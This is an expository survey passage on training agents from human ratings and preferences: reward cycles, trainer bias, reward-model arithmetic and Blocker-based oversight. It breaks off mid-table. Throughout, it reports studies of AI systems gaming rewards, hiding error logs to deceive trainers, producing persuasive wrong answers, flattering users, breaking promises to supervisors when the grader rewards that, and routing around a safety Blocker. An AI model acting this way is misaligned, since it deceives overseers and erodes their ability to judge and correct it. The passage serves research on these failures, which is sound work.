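A trainer who praises a skill less as the agent masters it can make TAMER forget the skill. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They first taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large rating. Then they taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. After they gave it a single reward for this, it moved forward.

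For example, suppose the robot predicts a rating of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward, so it stays. If the trainer then gives a reward of 1, the prediction for staying falls, say halfway, to 2.5. The robot now prefers moving forward, which is still at 3, because it is comparing a new rating of staying, given by a stricter standard, with an old rating of moving forward. Under COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely, because any positive rating does.

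The researchers built this scenario to expose the problem, and one of them was the trainer. In the same study, COACH learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The comparison doesn't isolate how each algorithm interprets ratings, because only COACH could credit a long series of past actions with one large reward.

COACH has the opposite weakness if a trainer uses a fixed standard. Each time the trainer gives a mediocre action a small positive rating, meaning "acceptable but not ideal", COACH makes that action more likely.

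### Positive reward cycles

Treating ratings as rewards can cause a more serious failure. Suppose a robot is three steps from a door, and the task ends when it gets there. The trainer gives +1 for every step towards the door and nothing for a step back. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the door is worth

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$$

The robot can also step forward, step back, step forward again and never finish. That is worth

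$$1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.6561 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26$$

A positive reward cycle is a loop in which the agent gains more reward than it loses before returning to where it started. A robot that maximises reward will pace back and forth forever in such a loop, even though the trainer never praised a wrong step.

The trainer can remove the cycle by criticising retreats or by making the last step worth much more. Here each step back would have to cost more than 0.71, or the last step would have to earn more than 4.74. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews a general method called potential-based shaping. It assigns each state a fixed number $\Phi$, the potential, and gives the agent an extra reward of

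$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. If one square has a potential of 1 and the next square has a potential of 2, stepping forward earns $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$ and stepping back earns $0.9 \times 1 - 2 = -1.1$. Going back and forth now loses reward, and the best policy for the task itself stays the best. But a trainer would have to criticise retreats in exactly the right proportion and never change the potentials, and people whose praise fades do not keep to a fixed schedule.

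Cycles also limit one of Shah and colleagues' results. They argue that Q-learning and E-COACH will learn the trainer's ideal policy if each correct action earns 1 and each incorrect one earns 0. Their argument assumes that the ideal policy keeps earning rewards forever, for a total of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. If the task stops at the door, however, the ideal policy earns only the 2.71 above, and pacing earns more. Q-learning still did well with such ratings in their simulated grid. A learner that explores little may reach the door because it never discovers the cycle.

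### People praise to communicate

A trainer who thought of praise as a reward the agent tries to collect would notice these loopholes and close them. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people do this. The experiment used a grid of nine squares. A path led up the left side and along the top to a house, and the other four squares were a garden that virtual dogs had to avoid. Thirty-nine people watched 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and rated each move on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1).

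The researchers then added up the ratings for a loop in which a dog follows the path for three steps, cuts through the garden and returns to the start. On average, the dog would gain 1.20 per loop, and 36 of the 39 people gave ratings with a positive total for the loop. Only one person's ratings would suit a dog trying to maximise reward.

About 17 people praised correct moves and criticised incorrect ones. Another 17 praised almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Perhaps this second group wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. A reward-maximising dog could exploit their ratings just by walking up and down the path.

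Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) report these results alongside further experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. People seemed to realise that dogs would enjoy the loop, since 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all.

In the next experiments, people trained one dog whose improvement the researchers had scripted. Praise for correct steps declined as the dog improved but did not stop. After the dog had two perfect days in the game, 24 of 37 people still gave ratings that added up to a net gain for walking the loop. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the average gain from the loop fell to 0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero, though people still praised the steps along the path. Their estimates of the dog's ability had an average correlation of about 0.95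 with its scripted ability. This supports COACH's assumption that trainers can judge a policy by watching, at least in a nine-square grid.

Finally, 540 people trained simulated dogs or children controlled by learning algorithms. Some algorithms maximised reward, while others treated each rating as evidence of what the trainer wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned the whole task, which included entering the house. The reward maximisers collected praise on the path without going in.

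The trainers could see this happening, but they did not reduce their praise for steps on the path any more than other trainers did. In one version, they praised those steps slightly more when training the learners that were best at planning for reward. Simulated trainers who rewarded only arrival and criticised retreats could teach every kind of learner, so the reward maximisers were able to learn the task. These results make the reward interpretation hard to defend as a model of what people mean. They do not settle whether people's standards are fixed or relative, because fading praise suggests relative standards while lasting praise for a mastered task suggests fixed ones.

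### Too much praise

People also tend to give more positive ratings than negative ones. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) cites a Tetris experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of trainers kept praising an agent that played terribly.

Generous praise makes cycles more likely, because occasional criticism no longer cancels the praise. Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In a later paper, they found that nearly all earlier researchers had avoided it, perhaps without realising, by choosing low discount factors. Programmed rewards are usually used with a discount factor of at least 0.9, but researchers who used human ratings had chosen values such as 0.7 and 0.75, and TAMER uses 0. In the example with the door, a robot on the last square finishes the task if the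 discount factor is below about 0.62.

With a low discount factor, the agent can't work out for itself that a dull step leads somewhere good, so the trainer has to rate nearly every kind of step. Knox and Stone therefore tried letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal. If the robot at the door goes straight back to its starting square and can keep earning praise, always walking forward is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, more than the 5.26 for pacing. With this change, they report the first successful learning from human ratings by an agent that looks far ahead. The change worked less well when the agent mostly updated its values for nearby states, as agents in large environments often must. Excess praise then caused problems even in tasks that never ended.

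Too much praise affects the other algorithms differently. If a trainer adds the same amount $c$ to every rating, COACH's average update doesn't change, because the probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(s,a)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}\, c = c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(s,a) = 0$$

But this holds only on average, and a person gives few ratings, so the agent may keep choosing whichever action it tried first. TAMER can get stuck in a similar way. If its model predicts zero for untried actions and the trainer praises everything, the first action it tries gets a higher predicted rating than the rest, so it may never try another. Comparisons, which engineers use to train language models, avoid this problem because choosing the better of two attempts requires no zero point.

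An agent's appearance may influence how generously people rate it. Eggers and colleagues showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of which showed clear failures. People gave 2.65 positive ratings for every negative one when the robot had a cute face with large eyes, and 1.71 when its eyes were smaller. This was a pilot study, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

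Eggers and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by randomly turning some praise into criticism when a trainer seemed too generous. This helped in a few small simulated tests, but their program needs a separate reward function to detect undeserved praise, and many trainers use ratings so that they don't have to write one.

### Delay

Because people need time to react, a trainer's rating typically comes 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it is meant for, according to figures cited by MacGlashan and colleagues. Their TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 further decisions before the rating arrived. If the robot had just stopped turning when praise for the turn arrived, the praise could teach it to stop.

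TAMER divides each rating among the recent actions the trainer was probably responding to. COACH assigns the rating to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier (six on the TurtleBot, or about 0.2 seconds). It also gives some credit to older actions through an eligibility trace, a running record in which each action's share fades with time. On the TurtleBot, that share faded by 5% per step for an ordinary reward. For a special reward of +4, it faded by only 0.01% per step, so a trainer could use this reward to reinforce everything the robot had done in the last minute or more. This is useful after a long correct sequence, but it also reinforces any mistakes made during that time.

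The right delay depends on the task. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had trainers rate an agent continuously by moving a mouse pointer up and down. They first tried this themselves and found that shifting the ratings by two seconds worked best in a bowling game, and by one second in two maze-searching games. They used the same shifts for every trainer, although reaction times differ.

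### Differences between trainers

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) observed that some trainers use silence as a signal. A trainer who usually praises good actions may stay silent to show disapproval, while one who mainly criticises may stay silent to show approval. They therefore designed algorithms that take the trainer's strategy into account. TAMER and COACH learn nothing from silence, and an agent that treats ratings as rewards records it as a reward of zero.

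GUIDE offers some evidence that the trainer matters. Fifty people with no experience of the games or the algorithm took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes, then each gave ten minutes of feedback per game. The 15 people with the highest test scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. The tests of mental rotation and of fitting shapes together best predicted the agents' performance overall, while reaction speed was linked to results in hide-and-seek, where the situation changes fastest.

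GUIDE treats ratings as rewards and adds them to the game's own score, yet its agents became better at the maze games, with success rates up to 30% higher than the same algorithm achieved without feedback. The games' scoring may have prevented positive reward cycles. An agent loses one point per step and the highest rating is +1, so it can never gain points overall by lingering, whereas finding the treasure earns it ten points.

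After the ten minutes, a neural network trained on the person's ratings rates the agent for another ten minutes. It predicts each rating from the current state and action, so it does not account for changes in the trainer's standard. If people judge as they did in the virtual-dog experiment, the network will keep giving positive ratings to actions that were good for a beginner, even after the person would have started to criticise them.

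## When the trainer's judgement is systematically wrong

A network that learns to predict a person's ratings also learns the person's mistakes. Whether those mistakes follow a pattern matters more than how many there are. An agent can tolerate a large share of random errors, but it can also fail badly even when every label it learned from was correct.

### Four kinds of error

| Error | Example |
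|---|---|
| Random slips | The trainer presses the wrong button now and then |
| Systematic bias | The trainer prefers confident answers, whether or not they are right |
| Judging only what is visible | The trainer approves a clean log, but the agent has hidden the error messages |
| Never seeing some situations | The trainer labels shots at the left barrier, but the agent never goes near the other two |

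The label errors in Road Runner could have been either slips or bias. The people rating the virtual dog shifted their standard as the dog improved, which is a bias that changes over time. Different kinds of error also combine. A person with three minutes to check a long answer will see only part of it, and may then judge it by how confident it sounds.

### How each error reaches the reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A network called a reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agents tried to maximise the predicted reward. Engineers later used the same method for language models, with pairs of answers instead of clips.

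The reward model gives each clip a total reward $r$ and predicts that people will choose clip A over clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

This depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so the share of people who choose A determines the fitted gap:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{P}{1-P}$$

If 80% of people rightly prefer A to B, A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. If 10% of the labels are then flipped at random, A keeps 90% of its own votes and gains 10% of B's, so its share falls to $0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 74\%$. A's reward is still higher, but only by 1.05.

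Random slips do some harm because they shrink large gaps the most. If 99% of people prefer a poor move to a catastrophe, the gap should be 4.60, but the same rate of slips reduces it to 2.11. This understates how much worse the catastrophe is than ordinary poor play.

A bias shared by many trainers can make a reward model score a wrong answer above the right one. Suppose people can't check the content of two answers, and 60% of them choose the wrong one because it sounds confident. A reward model fitted to their choices gives the wrong answer a reward 0.41 higher. With 100 labels, the 95% range for the fitted gap is about 0.02 to 0.83. With 10,000 labels, it narrows to between 0.37 and 0.45, so the extra labels make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

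The agent can also turn a slight bias in the trainers' judgement into a consistent habit. If trainers favour the wrong answer 60% of the time, the agent won't simply match that rate. It tries to maximise reward, so it will give the higher-scoring wrong answer nearly every time unless something else in its training prevents this.

If two clips look the same but differ in something the trainer can't see, the trainer will choose each about half the time. The network then learns to predict about the same reward for both, however much the hidden difference matters. For situations that nobody has labelled, the predicted reward depends on how the network generalises from labelled ones.

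Christiano and colleagues tested this last problem by collecting labels only at the beginning of training. A program produced the labels from the game's true score, so none of them was wrong. Even so, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the agent's early play, and that part was not enough for the situations the agent reached later.

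Christiano and colleagues also compared people's labels with this program's perfect labels. In most of the Atari games, people's labels worked about as well or slightly worse, often matching the results from 40% fewer of the program's labels. They suggest three possible reasons for the shortfall: people made mistakes, people labelling the same run disagreed, and people worked at uneven speeds, which concentrated the labels in a few kinds of situation. They did not measure how much each contributed.

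In the racing game Enduro, people's labels differed from the score in a way that helped the agent. People tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. A standard agent trained on the score rarely overtook by chance, so it had little to learn from, and it did worse than the agent trained on human labels. A consistent bias can therefore be useful if it favours progress towards the goal, although each result with real people comes from a single run.

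### Judging only what is visible

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes another early experiment, in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it held its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. The people comparing clips judged sensibly from what they saw, but the clips didn't show the distance between the hand and the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

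Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse such cases mathematically. Their trainer sees an observation $o$, such as a log, and forms a belief about what really happened. The trainer then compares the returns $G$ they expect under that belief:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o'])\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the trainer picks the option that looks better.

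In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. The trainer sees no error message in the log and thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't attempt the installation. The trainer therefore gives a reward of $0.1 \times (-6) = -0.6$, instead of the −5 for a visible error. Hiding the error raises the reward by 4.4, although it makes the outcome 1 point worse. It would lower the reward only if the trainer thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than five in six.

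A suspicious trainer can cause the opposite problem. If the trainer assumes that a silent log means nothing happened, the agent learns to print long reports that the trainer would rather not read. Lang and colleagues compare the agent to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever the trainer's limited view leads to a worse policy. Let $J$ be the true value of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the value it appears to have. The difference is the average amount by which the trainer overestimates the agent's results, $E^+$, minus the average amount by which they underestimate them, $E^-$:

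$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose the best policy is worth 10 but looks worth 8 to the trainer, while another is worth 7 but looks worth 9. Training selects the second. Apparent value minus true value is −2 for the best policy and 2 for the selected one, so the trainer must overestimate the selected policy more, or underestimate it less, than the best one. Lang and colleagues name both effects, neither of which requires intent on the agent's part. They call greater overestimation deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better by misleading the trainer, and reduced underestimation overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to make a better impression.

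The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a trainer who follows the formula above, and observations without randomness. Real trainers are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training on human approval affects people's ability to spot errors. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check whether what people approved was correct.

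They recruited 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with programming experience for the second. For each task they drew 250 questions and had participants judge the model's output from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

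After training, people approved more of the output, but its correctness barely improved:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

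The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions the model could answer don't affect it.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the later outputs, so reduced effort does not explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong answers, however, had changed. Before training, an argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. The faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

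Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct output. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

However, the programming result doesn't directly measure the effect of people's labels, because the reward didn't use any. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward imitated human judgement quite well. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts. The experiment shows that a model trained against a crude imitation of human checking can also fool real people.

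The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each, and much weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model might get more answers right, or be more persuasive when it is wrong, and these results don't show which effect would be larger.

### An update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

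OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

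An added reward can have this effect even if the old one stays in place. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer 1 point less than an honest one, and users' ratings give it 2 points more. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points less than the honest one overall. At a weight of 0.6, it scores 0.2 points more, and training starts to favour it.

OpenAI has not published the real weights. It calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that tested each change separately, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

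OpenAI's checks before release failed. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but this test relied on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it could not expose a bias in that approval. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no tests specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called that decision wrong.

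### Learning what the grader wants

So far, the agent has learned whatever behaviour the trainer's judgements rewarded. A capable language model could also learn to work out what its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards, and then do that. These two kinds of learning are hard to tell apart as long as the grader's criteria stay the same.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. The documents described only the preferences, not how AI models behave,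 so that the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
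| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early on and 78 later. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little. The researchers therefore think that the later versions had become more sensitive to the grader, not just to instructions in general.

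The rise was weaker on some tests, and the models did not always recall the documents. The documents may also have made one side more persuasive in ways the researchers didn't notice. The late version broke its promise almost as often before it had read any documents as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, so its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader valued honesty.

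If the same holds for human trainers, a bias could matter even if it never appears in the labels, because a model could act on what it believes the trainer prefers. This is an inference, since the grader in these documents was automated.

Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can also make its conduct harder to judge. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run of this kind in which the share of reward hacks (ways of gaming the scoring) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

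### From games to language models

The arithmetic of pairwise choices applies unchanged to language models, because engineers commonly fit their reward models with the same formula. The theorem by Lang and colleagues covers both cases if its assumptions hold.

The Space Invaders case applies to language models only as an analogy. The agent's movements determined which screens the trainers saw, whereas engineers usually choose the prompts a language model receives in training. The model therefore can't avoid a topic the way the ship avoided two barriers, but it can stop giving a certain kind of answer, and then nobody labels that kind any more. The Pong agent with the endless rallies is a closer parallel, because its reward model also had to score behaviour that had changed since the labelling.

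None of the language model studies above used blocking, so they provide no evidence on whether blocking one behaviour would make a language model avoid related behaviours that the trainer wanted to keep.

HIRL's Blocker and a reward model both imitate human labels, but their mistakes have different effects. When the Blocker wrongly allows an action, the agent has a reason to repeat that action only if it earns points in the game, whereas a reward model that wrongly favours an answer rewards the agent for giving it.

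### What each remedy can fix

Researchers have proposed several remedies, but each addresses only some of the four errors. The entries here combine the experimental evidence with what follows from how each remedy works:

| Remedy | Random slips | Systematic bias | Judging only what is visible | Never seeing some situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several trainers | Yes | Only biases they don't share | No, if they all see the same thing | No, if they all label the same data |
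| A model of the trainer's errors | Yes | Only with some independently checked answers | Sometimes | No |
| Better information for the trainer | A few | If people were biased because they couldn't check | Yes, for whatever it reveals | No |
| A written standard | No | If trainers can tell whether the agent meets it | No | No |
| AI assistance | Probably | Uncertain | If it finds what is hidden | If it generates new cases |

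**Several trainers.** Suppose a panel decides each label by majority vote. With the random slips from the earlier example, each member is right 74% of the time. With the shared bias towards confident answers, each is right 40% of the time. If the members vote independently, the panel's chance of being right is:

| Panel size | Random slips | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 40% |
| 11 | 96% | 25% |
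| 101 | Almost 100% | 2% |

A larger panel makes a shared bias worse. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so a panel of these people would often have been wrong together. A close vote can still be a useful warning. If 40% of trainers disagree with the rest, someone could check that answer more carefully before it becomes a label.

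Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption corrects for random slips if the rate is about right, but it amplifies a shared bias. If 60% of people choose the confident wrong answer, the correction treats five percentage points of the votes on each side as random and removes them. The wrong answer then has $55/90$, or 61%, of the remaining votes, and its lead in the learned reward grows from 0.41 to 0.45.

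Correcting the bias itself would require knowing its size. People would make the same choices whether they valued both answers equally and leaned towards confidence by 0.41, or valued the right answer 1 point more and leaned towards confidence by 1.41. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, one can't learn both what people want and how they choose from their choices alone. A set of expert-checked answers could show how large the lean is, at least until the agent finds a different way to impress people.

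Lang and colleagues tested the most favourable case, in which the learning program is given a simulated trainer's exact beliefs on seeing each log. On four small installation problems, ordinary training led to the wrong action every time. The program given the trainer's beliefs chose the best action in three of the four, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

The remaining failure occurred because the trainer could not tell whether the agent had used the command that hides errors. A successful installation produces the same log either way. If the trainer thinks both cases equally likely and values the log at 5, the two cases could be worth 5 each, or 0 and 10. The trainer cannot resolve this by making more comparisons, and a program that assigns 10 to the case where the agent used the command will teach it to hide errors.

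When the comparisons leave no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But nobody can write down what a real person believes about every part of a computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about only the features that affect the reward.

The white lines in the robot's scene worked because they supplied the specific information missing from the camera's view. The programmers could run the code, but they still accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs after training because their few simple tests didn't cover the cases in which those programs failed.

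Lang and colleagues mention mixing many quick judgements with a few thorough ones in which the trainer sees everything. The effect depends on what the trainer learns from the thorough ones. In the installation example, suppose the trainer fully inspects one log in ten and the agent's reward is the average of all the judgements. The reward for hiding a failure falls only from −0.6 to −1.14, still far better than the −5 for not hiding it. Inspections become much more effective if they also make the trainer suspicious of the other nine logs, because hiding no longer earns more reward once the trainer puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

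A clear written instruction can improve people's labels. Christiano and colleagues told people to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was standing upright, which anyone watching can see. The agent then learned significantly better than with labels based on the true reward, although this too was a single run with human labels.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the GPT-4o update came out. But users rating an answer have no reason to consult it, and OpenAI had not built a test for sycophancy. OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations. A standard also can't help a trainer who can't tell whether the agent has met it. The readers were, in effect, already trying to apply the standard "prefer correct answers".

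**AI assistance.** Another model can help the trainer by criticising an answer, breaking a task into smaller parts, writing tests, or arguing against the first model. This could address errors that the other remedies miss, because a program can read a log of several thousand lines and generate situations that the agent rarely reaches. The models that Wen and colleagues trained with a correct reward give some indirect support. For programming, that reward required passing the full set of tests, 34 per problem on average, so an assistant that reliably wrote such tests could make people's verdicts much more accurate.

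Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance have not tested it on subtle errors that mislead people. An assistant trained on human approval may also rate the same wrong answers as correct.

Their test of an automated detector shows the risk of relying on easier cases. The detector checks a model's internal activity for signs of a faulty answer. It separated good programs from bad almost perfectly when tested on a model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. But it did little better than guessing on programs from the model that had learned to pass simple tests.

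## Testing what the agent learned before supervision is reduced

An agent that causes no accidents under a Blocker may have learned to avoid them, or the Blocker may still be stopping it from causing one every few minutes. The accident count is zero in both cases, so it can't show whether the agent would be safe without the Blocker.

### Penalties without blocks

Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that were penalised for catastrophes. A person blocked every catastrophic action during an initial period, but after that the agents were not blocked. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but in all three games the rate seemed to level off above zero. The Pong agent kept causing catastrophes even though the penalty outweighed any possible gain.

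One possible reason is chance. The Pong agent used A3C, which gives each action a probability and then draws one at random, so even a very unlikely action comes up now and then. The other possible reason is that the network kept losing what it had learned. To find out, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the HIRL agent attempted catastrophes in Pong while the Blocker stopped them. They removed the element of chance by making the agent always take its most probable action, and they switched off learning by setting the learning rate to zero:

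| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable | On | 0.079 |
| Drawn at random | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable | Off | 0 |

Removing chance while the agent was still learning raised the rate of attempts to enter the forbidden zone more than sixfold, so chance was not the main cause. Switching off learning cut the rate to a quarter, and removing chance as well eliminated the remaining attempts. The network had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, but further learning kept undoing this. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 0.3.

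Saunders and colleagues don't explain why the agent did worse when it chose actions without randomness. Probably it sometimes came to rank the forbidden action highest, and an agent that always takes its top-ranked action will then take the forbidden one every time.

The zero in the last row comes from a network that was frozen at a good moment. If it had been frozen when the probability was 0.3, the fault would have been permanent.

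### Why a safe agent forgets

In catastrophic forgetting, a neural network loses an old skill while learning something else, because the same weights serve both. A3C is especially prone to it because it keeps no store of old transitions. The Pong agent updated its network every 20 steps and then discarded them. After its catastrophe attempts fell to one per 100,000 frames, about 5,000 updates passed between penalties, and nothing in those updates kept the forbidden move unlikely.

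A successful Blocker keeps the agent out of the forbidden zone, so the agent never learns from what happens there and loses most of the experience that could remind it to stay out. Under HIRL, the only reminder left is the penalty for a blocked attempt, which comes only after the agent has started to forget. Masking removes the action before the agent chooses, so it leaves no reminder. Switching off the Blocker would normally switch off its penalties too, and an agent that kept learning could then return to the zone and stay there.

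Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, point out that a large penalty stops deterring a DQN agent from catastrophes once they have left its memory. They imagine a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to keep learning not to. A large memory only delays this forgetting.

A parking experiment shows the delay, although it involved no trainer. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) taught simulated cars four kinds of parking in turn, for 500,000 steps each. PPO, which discards old data, lost the first skill soon after the second task began. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with a memory of a million steps, kept it until about step 1,250,000, when half of the examples of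 the first task had dropped out of memory. When the four tasks alternated at random, the agents learned them about as well as when each was taught separately.

The Space Invaders agent had a memory of the same size, so any penalty from its first 100,000 steps would have been gone by step 1,100,000, less than halfway through its training.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a permanent store of danger states, meaning the states that came shortly before a catastrophe. A second network, the fear model, learns from this store to estimate the probability $F(s')$ that a catastrophe is close. The agent's learning target then becomes, leaving out discounting,

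$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the fear. If $\lambda$ is 10 and the fear model gives a state a probability of 0.9, the target falls by 9, however long ago the agent last had an accident. *FAITH* (2026) similarly keeps old unsafe and near-unsafe transitions in memory while the agent's policy changes. The original fear model needs real catastrophes to learn from. HIRL's labelled frames might do instead, since they record dangerous attempts that never became accidents, but nobody has reported trying this.

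### Testing the Blocker on other agents

The Pong Blocker learned from the mistakes of a single A3C agent. Saunders and colleagues then used it to supervise A3C agents with other network designs and settings, a Double DQN agent, and an A3C agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe without preventing the agents from mastering the game.

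In Pong, an agent that sought out catastrophes tested the Blocker harder than an ordinary agent, which soon stops trying to cause them. But the forbidden zone in Pong is just a strip of the screen. Road Runner was harder, and its reward led even an ordinary agent to seek catastrophes. If Road Runner dies at exactly the right time on Level 1, the agent gets to repeat part of the level, where it earns more than it could on Level 2. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. An agent trained from the start to die might have found that corner much sooner, but Saunders and colleagues report such a test only for Pong.

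They could also tell this exploit from ordinary lapses by the score. Earlier bursts of deaths had come with a lower score, whereas an agent using the exploit scores higher the more often it dies.

A Blocker that passes such tests may be ready to replace the person, but the tests give no information about the agent's own policy. In Pong, the agent trained to seek catastrophes had the same accident record under the Blocker as all the other agents.

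### When the filter comes off

A recent experiment with robot teams shows how large the difference between a safe system and a safe policy can be. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to cross an arena without hitting obstacles or each other. A safety filter, a program that changes unsafe actions into the nearest safe ones, kept training free of collisions. They then removed the filter. These are the shares of episodes with a collision, all for policies trained with three robots:

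| Training | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
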